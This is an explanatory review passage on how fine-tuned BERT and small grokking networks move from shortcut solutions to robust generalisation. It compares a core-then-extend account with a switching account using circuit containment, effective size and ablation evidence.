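# How fine-tuned language models come to generalise: extending a shared core or switching between solutions

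## Shortcuts and late generalisation in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on labelled examples of one task, after the model has learned from a large body of general text. A fine-tuned model can reach high accuracy using a shortcut, a rule that works on the training distribution but fails on inputs designed to break it. With more training, the model often improves on those inputs too, which suggests that it has learned a more robust solution, one that stays correct where the shortcut fails. Researchers disagree about whether the model reaches this solution by keeping the parts that compute the shortcut and adding others that build on them, or by holding separate solutions and switching from one to the other.

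### The model and its parts

Much of the evidence comes from BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it in two stages. In pre-training, the network learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words and to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, adds a new output layer (the classifier), and adjusts all the weights on labelled examples. For tasks like the ones described here, Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned for three epochs, or passes over the training data.

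BERT is a transformer that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a vector for each token (768 numbers in the base-sized model). The vector passes through the layers, and each part of a layer takes it as input and adds a result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because the contributions are added, a later part can use what an earlier part contributed, and an experimenter can remove one part's contribution while leaving the rest of the sum in place.

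Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens in the input, takes a weighted average of information from their vectors, and adds a transformed version of that average to the token's own vector. For example, if "doctor" appears in two consecutive sentences, a head can give the second occurrence most of the weight when updating the first, and so encode that the word appears in both.

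An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer handles each token separately. It expands its vector to four times the original length, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the result back and adds it to the stream.

If X is the residual stream at the entrance to a layer, and h₁ to h₁₂ are the outputs of its twelve heads, then, leaving aside a normalisation step, attention produces

X′ = X + h₁(X) + … + h₁₂(X)

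and the MLP layer turns this into X′ + MLP(X′). BERT-base, the version in most of the experiments, has 12 such layers and 110 million parameters, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. These heads and MLP layers are the components that researchers keep or remove as wholes when they take the network apart.

### Two tasks and the tests that break their shortcut

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, the standard dataset for the task. Annotators read a sentence and wrote three others, one that was definitely correct given the first, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The training set has 392,702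 pairs. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me".

A model can do well on many such pairs without understanding either sentence. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the answer in MNLI is usually entailment, and a model that has learned this regularity can answer without using the grammar. Take the premise "The doctor advised the president" and the hypothesis "The president advised the doctor". The two sentences differ only in word order, which the word-overlap shortcut ignores, so it gives "entailment". That is wrong because the premise does not establish whether the president advised anybody.

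McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built an adversarial test set, HANS, from pairs like this one. They wrote templates for thirty kinds of sentence pair and generated 1,000 examples of each kind. The templates target three versions of the shortcut, each a special case of the one before: a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words (lexical overlap), any unbroken stretch of its words (subsequence), or any complete phrase in its parse tree (constituent). The shortcut gives the right answer in only half of the templates. They merged "contradiction" and "neither" into a single label, non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%.

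| Test set | First sentence | Second sentence | Shortcut's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | entailment | entailment |
| HANS, subject-object swap | The doctor advised the president. | The president advised the doctor. | entailment | non-entailment |
| HANS, subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | entailment | non-entailment |
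| HANS, constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | entailment | non-entailment |
| PAWS-QQP | How are noble gases stable? | How are stable gases noble? | duplicate | not duplicate |

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tests four models trained on MNLI. One was BERT, fine-tuned from pre-trained weights, and the others were three older designs that learned from MNLI alone. All four were nearly perfect on the HANS pairs where the shortcut works, but most accuracies were below 10% on the pairs where it fails. BERT did somewhat better than the rest on lexical overlap, but scored 0% on subject-object swaps. Sentence difficulty does not explain this pattern. Crowdworkers got 76% of a sample right and linguists 97%, and the crowdworkers' errors were split almost equally between the two labels.

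The second task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. QQP (Quora Question Pairs) holds about 400,000 labelled pairs from the question-and-answer site Quora, and the same shortcut works on it. According to Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, only about 1,000 of the pairs contain exactly the same words in a different order, and in 80% of those the questions mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues therefore made new pairs by swapping words within Quora questions, using a language model to keep the results fluent, and had five people label each pair. The resulting dataset, PAWS-QQP, has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases. The test set consists of 677 of the 12,665 pairs. BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS-QQP. A program that labelled every pair a duplicate would score about as well on PAWS-QQP.

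In-domain accuracy is accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data, here MNLI or QQP. Out-of-domain accuracy is accuracy on data designed to make the shortcut fail, here HANS or PAWS-QQP.

BERT can learn to handle these cases when the training data contain enough of them. Adding about 12,000 PAWS-QQP pairs to the QQP training set raised its accuracy on PAWS-QQP to 85.0% without changing its accuracy on QQP. McCoy and colleagues got a similar improvement on HANS by adding 30,000 examples, although some of that improvement may come from memorising templates. On the original training data, giving up the shortcut would improve a model's performance very little.

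### The same training, a hundred times

The 0% on subject-object swaps came from a single fine-tuned model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested how much such a figure depends on chance by fine-tuning BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, each time for three epochs from the same pre-trained weights. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

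The 100 models' in-domain accuracy, measured on MNLI, ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Their accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Accuracy ranged from 4% to 76% on another lexical-overlap case, in which the premise contains a prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors").

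The seed mattered most for the kinds of HANS sentence that at least some runs had begun to get right. It made less difference on passive sentences that break the shortcut, where no run scored above 4%, and on the subsequence pairs as a group, where none scored above 14%.

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that training favours equally, so small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. This is a conjecture, because they measured only the models' answers. It is clearer that an MNLI score is almost no help in identifying which rule a model has learned, and that one training run is weak evidence of how BERT generalises.

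### Out-of-domain accuracy rises late

Fine-tuning usually lasts three epochs. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base for 20 epochs and tested it after each one. In-domain accuracy, measured on MNLI and QQP, levelled off at around epoch 3, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS-QQP kept rising until about epoch 10.

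The size of the late rise depends on the comparison. Tu and colleagues describe it as an improvement of more than 30%, but the final accuracies they report are much closer to those of earlier, shorter runs: 62.5% against 53.8% on HANS, and 36.1% against 33.5% on PAWS-QQP. A model that followed the shortcut on every pair would score 50% on HANS and roughly 31% on PAWS-QQP, so the longer-trained models partly escaped the shortcut on HANS but hardly did on PAWS-QQP. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found the same order of events in their own BERT models, again with a smaller effect on PAWS-QQP. On HANS, their models' accuracy rose late on only some kinds of sentence and never rose much on the others.

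Tu and colleagues trace the late rise to a small number of training examples. MNLI contains 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment. An earlier count found 261, presumably under a stricter definition. QQP contains 247 non-duplicate pairs in which both questions use the same words. These minority examples are so few that a model could get all 727 in MNLI wrong and lose less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on that training set. In-domain accuracy can therefore level off long before the model learns to classify them correctly.

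To test the idea, they removed non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those of highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell for every pre-trained model they tried, and most models were near chance with 6.4% removed. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not lower accuracy. The 6.4% is probably a share of the whole training set, which would be about 25,000 pairs, so the test is better evidence for the importance of high-overlap pairs in general than for that of the 727 pairs in particular.

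In a cleaner test on QQP, training on several datasets at once had raised the model's accuracy on PAWS-QQP to 45.9%. Removing just 228 minority examples from QQP lowered that to 38.2%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 44.3%.

The timing also fits. Tu and colleagues tracked the MNLI non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap during training. The loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind levelled off at around epoch 10, at about the same time as accuracy on HANS, whereas accuracy over all pairs levelled off at around epoch 5.

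PAWS-QQP seems to lag because its minority pattern is harder to learn. Its sentences average 20.7 words, against 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex syntax. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each set, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS-QQP. The couple of hundred examples of the pattern in QQP may be too few for models to learn it.

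Pre-training also matters. The same architecture, trained on MNLI from random weights, scored 49.9% on HANS even though its training data contained the same counterexamples. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had already argued that BERT very probably has the grammatical information needed to handle swaps, because other work had found that it does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. In their view, BERT fails on swaps because MNLI does not make clear how to apply that information to inference.

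### The open question

The minority examples explain which data drive the late rise and roughly when it happens, but not what changes in the network between epoch 3 and epoch 10. At epoch 3 the model mostly follows the word-overlap shortcut. By epoch 10 it gets a good share of the shortcut-breaking pairs right, while its in-domain accuracy barely changes. The new behaviour might depend on the components that computed word overlap all along, or on others that work without them. Accuracy curves look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires examining the model's internals.

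The two findings that need explaining date from 2019 and 2020 and concern models that are small by present standards. They remain useful because researchers know the shortcut in advance and have test pairs on which it gives the wrong answer, so they can measure shortcut and robust behaviour separately, in the whole model or any part of it. It is uncertain whether the explanation also holds for much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with seven billion parameters or more might come to generalise differently.

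## What the two accounts claim and predict

The two accounts disagree about which components a model uses before and after the late rise in out-of-domain accuracy. Let S be the set of components that compute the shortcut, and R the set that compute the robust solution. The model gives the shortcut's answers when only S is left intact and every other component is removed or replaced by its average activation. It gives correct answers when only R is left intact.

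According to the core-then-extend account, S lies inside R, and the added components (those in R but not in S) use the outputs of S. Bhaskar and colleagues proposed this account after pruning fine-tuned BERT models. According to the switching account, S and R share few or no components, and R replaces S in determining the model's answers. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) proposed this account in *A Tale of Two Circuits* for small networks trained from scratch.

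Each account therefore makes one claim about which components belong to the two sets and another about what those components do. A model in which R contains all of S could still fail to fit the core-then-extend account, if the added components did not use S's outputs. A model could also contain two disjoint subnetworks without switching between them, if both contributed to its answers throughout training.

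### Containment and effective size

Containment is the share of the shortcut's components that the robust solution also uses:

containment = |S ∩ R| / |S|

Containment is 1 when S lies inside R and 0 when the sets are disjoint. Studies of circuits more often report intersection over union, |S ∩ R| / |S ∪ R|, which falls as R grows even if R keeps every component of S. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports both that measure and the intersection divided by the size of the smaller circuit, which equals containment when S is the smaller set. Its circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting sequence items have an intersection over union of 0.36 to 0.42, and an overlap of about 0.60 relative to the smaller circuit.

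Containment needs a baseline, because if R holds 72 of BERT's 144 heads, a randomly chosen S will have half its heads in R on average. MLP layers raise the figure further, because almost every circuit includes them. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found every MLP layer in every circuit it compared, and removing the parts common to all the circuits cut them to half their size or less. Counting only heads is therefore more informative.

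Effective size is the number of components in the smallest subnetwork T that matches the accuracy of the full model M on a dataset D, within a margin m:

effective size = min { |T| : |accuracy of M on D − accuracy of T on D| ≤ m }

Bhaskar and colleagues set m at 3%. Merrill and colleagues used a related but stricter measure, the number of neurons left in a pruned network that still gives the same prediction as the full one on every input. BERT-base's 156 components allow about 10⁴⁷ subnetworks, too many to test, so a pruning method gives only an upper limit on the true minimum size.

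Effective size depends heavily on the choice of D. Before the model generalises, it gets nearly all shortcut-breaking pairs wrong, so a subnetwork that labels every pair "entailment" matches it almost perfectly. Effective size measured on those pairs alone therefore starts small almost by definition, and it has to grow once the model begins to get them right. Bhaskar and colleagues also measured effective size on an equal mix of in-domain and out-of-domain data, which removes much of the problem because the subnetwork must then match the model on ordinary pairs too.

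### A worked example

The table describes an invented network with nine components, in which S = {1, 2, 3} computes the shortcut. Training then produces one of three robust solutions, and no other subnetwork can do the task. "Shortcut accuracy" is the full model's accuracy on inputs where the shortcut gives the right answer, and "robust accuracy" is its accuracy on inputs where the shortcut fails. The last two columns show the effect of ablating all of S after the model has generalised.

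| Robust solution R | Containment | Intersection over union | Shortcut accuracy without S | Robust accuracy without S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | falls | falls |
| {4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9} | 0/3 = 0 | 0/9 = 0 | unchanged | unchanged, or rises |
| {3, 4, 5, 6} | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | falls if 3 matters to R | falls if 3 matters to R |

With R = {1, …, 6}, ablating S destroys both the shortcut and the inputs that components 4, 5 and 6 depend on. Shortcut accuracy can still be high in practice. On HANS, for example, a damaged network that defaults to "entailment" will score well on the pairs where the shortcut works.

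With R = {4, …, 9}, the shortcut disappears but accuracy does not fall, because a robust solution also gives the right answer wherever the shortcut does. Robust accuracy can rise if S was still adding wrong answers to the residual stream.

R = {3, 4, 5, 6} fits neither account. If components 4, 5 and 6 all depend on component 3, ablating S does as much damage as it does when R = {1, …, 6}. Ablating only components 1 and 2 distinguishes these two cases, because it does damage when R = {1, …, 6} but not when R = {3, 4, 5, 6}.

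Effective size is less useful here. On data that mix both kinds of input, it rises from 3 to 6, 6 and 4 respectively, so it increases even when the model has switched to an entirely new set of components. On in-domain data alone, it stays at 3 as long as S still works, because the shortcut is enough there.

A containment of 1 also does not show whether components 4, 5 and 6 use the outputs of S. All six components might contribute to the answer in parallel, and ablating S would still impair performance. Path patching can determine which is the case by changing what one component passes to another, leaving its other connections alone, and measuring the effect on the answer. A head can read only what earlier layers have written, so an added head that comes before every component of S cannot be using S's outputs.

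### Same components, same computation

Containment compares lists of components, but a model can carry out the same computation with different components. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested language models throughout pre-training on completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a model with 160 million parameters, one attention head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and path patching showed the same sequence of steps throughout. Measuring containment between an early and a late checkpoint would not have revealed that the steps stayed the same.

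The opposite mismatch seems to be common. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five language models. They compared the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with the damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits. When the circuits consisted of heads and MLP layers, ablating the task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage with one extraction method and 5.4 with another. For circuits of individual MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Many of the shared heads and MLP layers therefore seem to be needed for almost any task. High containment is better evidence for a core if the same heads appear less often in circuits for an unrelated task.

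Two circuits can also have the same components but connect them differently. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that circuits for different tasks overlap substantially more in their components than in their connections. A containment figure for components alone does not measure how information flows between them.

### Why "fixed" is a strong word

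It is tempting to restate the core-then-extend account as the claim that a model builds on a fixed core. "Fixed" is the strongest word in that sentence, because it could mean any of four things:

- The components of S stay in use.
- Each of them goes on computing the same function, for example by attending to repeated words.
- Their outputs keep the same role in the answer.
- Their weights do not change.

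The shared-core account requires only that the core components stay in use and that the added components read their outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, so the core's weights almost never stay fixed. A head's role can also change while its function stays the same. For example, a head that detects repeated words may at first push the answer towards "entailment", and later provide the information other heads use to select which words to compare for their order.

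The function itself can change too. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained very small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. In most training examples, the largest integer had the same parity as the sum, so the models could use it as a shortcut. The clearest results come from models with two layers of two heads each, trained on data in which the shortcut worked 90% of the time. Early on, their heads generally attended more to larger integers, which picks out the largest. In the runs that went on to solve the task, attention to the largest integer fell to 22% on average, compared with 62% in the runs that did not. The heads' outputs to the residual stream also came to track parity more closely in the successful runs.

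At the point of generalisation, nearly all heads in the two-layer models met Chou and Hoang's test for a robust head. Among other things, the test requires that ablating the head lowers accuracy both where the shortcut works and where it fails. Containment would therefore be close to 1, even though the attention pattern the shortcut used had largely disappeared. A network with four heads has little room for disjoint solutions, and Chou and Hoang describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational. Still, the example shows that a network can keep a component without keeping its function, and that containment measures only whether the component stays.

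### End of training, other runs and dormant solutions

Researchers can look for S by pruning the finished model until only the shortcut is left, or by examining a checkpoint from before the late rise. If the S from the finished model lies inside R, the two solutions overlap at the end of training. Showing that the model used those components first and then built on them requires an S from the early checkpoint. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures something close to containment by tracking how much of the original model's circuit survives as fine-tuning improves performance on a new task. At peak performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had kept 15.8 percentage points more of the circuit than supervised fine-tuning had. How much is reused may therefore depend on the training method as well as on the task.

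The wide spread among McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 BERT models does not show that any one of them switched solutions during training, because different runs might have extended different cores. Comparing components across runs makes sense only if the runs share a starting point. Fine-tuned copies of BERT begin with the same attention heads in the same places, but when networks start from different random weights, head 3 of layer 2 may do a different job in each network.

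The switching account also leaves open what happens to the old solution. Training may remove it, so that S no longer computes the shortcut even on its own. Merrill and colleagues describe removal, in which the neurons that dominated early on "die out" as their weights shrink. Or the model may suppress S, which still computes the shortcut while R outweighs it. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) cites earlier reports that fine-tuning can bypass a capability without deleting it, or put a thin wrapper around capabilities that stay in place.

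A return to the old behaviour does not show whether training had removed S or only suppressed it. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe "ungrokking", in which a network that had generalised perfectly falls back to low test accuracy. Chou and Hoang saw something similar when they penalised large weights more strongly. In their experiment, 21 of 30 runs reached perfect accuracy on cases where the shortcut fails, and 15 of those later fell back to near-shortcut performance. The old solution may have been dormant in such cases, or the network may have learned it again. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by running S alone just before the relapse.

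### More than one S and more than one R

So far S and R have each stood for a single set, but a network may contain several subnetworks that do the same job. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate subnetwork and found many that reproduced the full network's behaviour perfectly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines non-uniqueness in language models as strong when two circuits each match the full model's performance within a tolerance but share very few connections.

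*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a related effect in three small language models. For each two-step question, Yavuz picked 12 MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets to see which could change the model's preferred answer. The full group changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. These subsets can alter an answer but do not compute one by themselves, so the result is only indirect evidence about S and R.

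The extraction method adds to the uncertainty. Li and Subramani's two methods found circuits for the same task with an intersection over union of only 0.23, while one of those methods found circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. A single disjoint pair of S and R is therefore weak evidence of switching, since a different search might find an R that contains S, and a single nested pair is equally weak evidence of a core. Finding the same components in every subnetwork across repeated searches is stronger evidence of a core, and Bhaskar and colleagues define the heuristic core as these shared components. Two robust subnetworks with no component in common would refute the claim that every subnetwork shares a core, because S cannot lie inside both.

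### What each account predicts

In the table, "any version" marks what follows from an account as such. The other entries hold only under the condition they state.

| Measurement | Core-then-extend | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap: containment of S in R | Near 1 (any version) | Near 0, and no higher than chance (any version) |
| Effective size on mixed data as the model generalises | Rises (any version) | Falls only if R is smaller than S; rises if R is larger |
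| Robust accuracy after ablating S | Falls sharply (any version) | Does not fall (any version); rises only if S is suppressed but still active |
| S run alone after generalisation | Gives the shortcut's answers only if its components keep their function | Gives them only if training suppresses S; fails if training removes S |
| Order of appearance | S matters first, the added components later (any version) | S controls the answers first, R later (any version); R is present from the start only if the two compete throughout |

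A fall in effective size on mixed data would count against the core-then-extend account, since adding components to S cannot make the solution smaller. A rise would count only against the version of switching that Merrill and colleagues found, in which a small subnetwork replaces a large one. Bhaskar and colleagues treat a fall as one of the two main predictions of the competing-subnetworks hypothesis, but a model can switch between subnetworks without its effective size falling.

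Running S alone shows whether S has been removed or only suppressed, but it does little to distinguish the two accounts. We would expect to find S intact whether it is a core that other components build on or a competing solution that has become inactive.

Every head in a fine-tuned model exists from the start and may already do something useful, so here a component "appears" when the model begins to depend on it for the task. The shortcut comes first in both accounts, so the order alone cannot decide between them. Containment and ablation are the most direct tests, because the accounts differ on whether the later components still depend on the earlier ones. Ablation can still mislead. Yavuz cites earlier findings that backup heads take over when an experimenter removes the main ones, and that later layers can compensate for a missing layer. If robust accuracy survives the loss of S, R may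 never have depended on S, or other components may have compensated.

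## Small networks trained from scratch

The switching account comes from research on grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic and similar operations. These networks start from random weights and usually memorise their training examples before they learn the underlying rule. In these networks, S is the set of components that memorise, and R is the set that compute the rule.

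### Six or eight neurons out of a thousand

Merrill and colleagues studied sparse parity. The input is a string of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the numbers at three positions. These positions are the same for every string, but the network has to learn which they are from 1,000 training examples, out of about 10¹² possible strings.

The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons:

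f(x) = u · ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the sign of f(x) is the prediction. Merrill and colleagues trained the network five times, each time with a new random seed and a new training set. They set weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, to 0.01.

Effective sparsity, their stricter version of effective size, is the number of neurons in the active subnetwork. To find that subnetwork, they removed neurons one by one, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, and kept the fewest that still reproduced every prediction. Test accuracy stayed near chance long after the networks had fitted the training set, then jumped to 100%. At the jump, the active subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude, ending at 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two.

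Merrill and colleagues then examined how those few neurons had changed during training. Until shortly before the jump, their average norm (the overall size of their weights) was about the same as the other neurons'. It then grew rapidly while the other norms slowly decayed. At the jump, the few neurons on their own began to reproduce the full network's test predictions, and the rest of the network became worse at doing so. The pattern was the same with weight decay ten times weaker and with four relevant positions instead of three.

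The number eight has a simple explanation. Three values of ±1 can form 2³ = 8 patterns, and one neuron can detect one pattern. For example,

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 2)

equals 1 for the pattern (+1, −1, −1), where the first three terms add up to 3, and 0 for every other pattern, where they add up to 1 at most. With eight such neurons, exactly one is active for any input. The output layer gives a weight of +1 to the four patterns whose product is +1, and −1 to the other four, so the output equals the parity. The neurons ignore the other 37 positions, and the solution therefore works on strings that the network has never seen.

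Six neurons are also enough. Four of them detect the patterns with product +1 and have an output weight of +10. The other two have an output weight of −1, and each responds to two of the patterns with product −1 and to one with product +1, where the +10 outweighs the −1. A network with four neurons can compute the parity from the sum of the three values, but none of the five runs seems to have found that solution. Merrill and colleagues inferred the mechanism from the sizes alone and present it as speculation.

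Their evidence for two "largely distinct" subnetworks is that the neurons in the final subnetwork were inactive during memorisation, and the neurons that dominated during memorisation later shrank. They give no figure for how much of S is contained in R. The architecture also favours the switching account, because in a network with a single hidden layer, no hidden neuron receives another's output. The experiment could therefore have shown that R contained S, but not that the added neurons used the outputs of S, as the full core-then-extend account requires.

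### Why a rule can displace a memorised solution

Once a network gets every training example right, it is not obvious why anything should change. Varma and colleagues explain the change by weight decay. Their networks minimise

loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) ‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Cross-entropy depends on the logits, the scores that a network gives to the possible answers. It keeps falling as the correct logit moves further above the others, so a network can lower it even after every answer is right, usually by making its weights larger. Weight decay penalises larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller norm, and training can reduce the total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the inefficient one.

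On this explanation, grokking requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are sufficient by simulating two lookup tables, a generalising table that is correct on all inputs and a memorising table that is correct only on the training data. The simulation added the tables' logits and learned how much weight to give each. For the same logits, the generalising table had a norm of 1 and the memorising table a norm of 2, so the memorising table's penalty was four times as large. The generalising table grew slowly, began to affect the output noticeably at around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising table. When Varma and colleagues raised the generalising table's norm to 4, it never grew. When both tables learned equally fast, test loss fell at the same time as training loss.

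A rule should become more efficient than memorisation as the training set grows, because a memorising circuit has to store every new example. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by 113. They trained some one-layer transformers on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that they used the rule almost exclusively. The parameter norm needed to produce a given logit rose with the size of the training set in the memorising networks but not in the generalising ones.

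The same reasoning led them to predict ungrokking, in which a network stops generalising when training continues on a much smaller dataset. Test accuracy fell sharply to almost zero below a certain dataset size, and that size hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. Near the point where the two circuits are equally efficient, a network can also finish training with control divided between them. Of 200 runs close to that point, at least 6 clearly finished with intermediate test accuracy, 83% in one example.

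The amount of data needed to reach a given test accuracy also depends on where training starts. Networks that had already learned the rule fell to about 70% test accuracy when training continued on 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas a network trained from random weights reached a similar accuracy with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

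### The rule forms before test accuracy rises

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. It represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies, with w = 2πk/113 for a whole number k. The attention heads and MLP layer combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The score for a candidate answer c is then roughly

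Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

added up over the frequencies. For the correct c every cosine equals 1, and for any other c at least some of them are smaller. The main network used five frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues knew the rule, so they could separate its contribution to the logits from everything else. To compute restricted loss, they kept only the terms for the five frequencies. To compute excluded loss, they removed only those terms and measured the loss on the training data, so excluded loss is low as long as memorisation is enough to fit that data.

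| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

So the network spent about 8,000 epochs building the rule before test accuracy reflected it. During that time the memorised solution still added wrong answers on new inputs, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes as noise that hampers the rule. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and more steeply during cleanup, as expected from the efficiency argument. In the finished network, keeping only the five frequencies in the logits lowered the loss by 70%. The switching account predicts this effect when S is suppressed but still active.

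However, restricted and excluded loss divide up the network's output, whereas the two accounts are about its components. The transformer has only four attention heads and one MLP layer, which leaves little room for separate sets of heads. By the end of training, a single frequency explained most of the activity of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons. Unless the other 79 had done all the memorising, some neurons must have changed their function. The solutions clearly compete to determine the network's answer, but this is weaker evidence for disjoint components than the sparse parity result, in which a few neurons take over.

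### Learning the rule without memorising first

If the rule depended on the memorising components, a network should struggle to learn it without them. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, trained networks until they generalised, removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their initial values and trained again. On addition modulo 67, the pruned networks' test accuracy rose almost together with their training accuracy. Subnetworks taken before the original network had generalised did not fully generalise. Full networks with the same weight norm still generalised late, as did equally sparse networks made with other pruning methods, so which connections remain seems to matter. Minegishi and colleagues also turned a memorising network into a generalising one by pruning alone, without changing the remaining weights. The memorising network therefore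 already contained a usable subnetwork. That subnetwork could still have shared many weights with the memorising solution, because the best results came from keeping 30% of the weights, which is far more than a handful of neurons.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, found a way to remove the delay without training a network first. Their main task was to combine the 120 permutations of five objects. They used only the multiplication table to calculate a 16-dimensional subspace of the 120-dimensional space of embeddings (the vectors that represent the permutations), and predicted that a network must learn this subspace to generalise. When they restricted the embeddings to it, the median step at which test accuracy reached 95% fell from 64,050 to 150, and the network generalised even without weight decay. In ordinary runs, the embeddings moved towards the subspace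 long before test accuracy rose, and the memorising part of the logits faded as the generalising part became dominant.

Neither experiment rules out that an ordinary network reuses parts of its memorised solution, but they show that a network can learn the rule without building on that solution.

### A shrinking network may not have switched

The networks that Merrill and colleagues trained became sparse just as they generalised. Bhaskar and colleagues later looked for the same fall in effective size in fine-tuned BERT. Results from small networks are already reason to interpret such a fall cautiously.

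Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, examined the effective rank of weight matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions a matrix substantially uses. In one-layer transformers that learned modular addition, effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, whether that happened at step 6,500 or step 21,000. Limiting the rank from the start never made the networks generalise earlier, and limiting the rank of the embedding prevented generalisation in 15 of 20 runs. Compression in these networks therefore seems to result from generalisation. Other ways of reducing a network may work better. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that rules for reorganising neurons and connections sped up grokking on sparse parity and produced a compact circuit.

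Mehendale and Chopra also found a problem with counting only correct predictions. In an MLP trained with squared error, the number of directions needed to preserve test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 out of 128, but keeping the outputs within 10% of their original values still took at least 122. The correct output had moved further ahead of the others, so the outputs could change more before the prediction did. Effective sparsity also depends only on predictions, so part of its fall could have the same cause. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because most of the neurons' norms shrank towards zero.

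The training method also affects the circuit's final size. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager and Aceituno (2026) trained networks on modular addition with different learning rules. Every network that grokked used the same Fourier-based algorithm, but the number of neurons in the circuit varied with the learning rule. A circuit can also shrink without replacing an earlier solution. In *MINAR* (2026), a network trained to imitate a shortest-path algorithm generalised almost immediately, and regularisation then trimmed the circuit it was already using.

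### Networks that generalise by addition

Other small networks learn in stages, keeping what they learned before. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied linear networks, in which the layers multiply matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Under suitable conditions their loss splits into one term for each feature i of the data:

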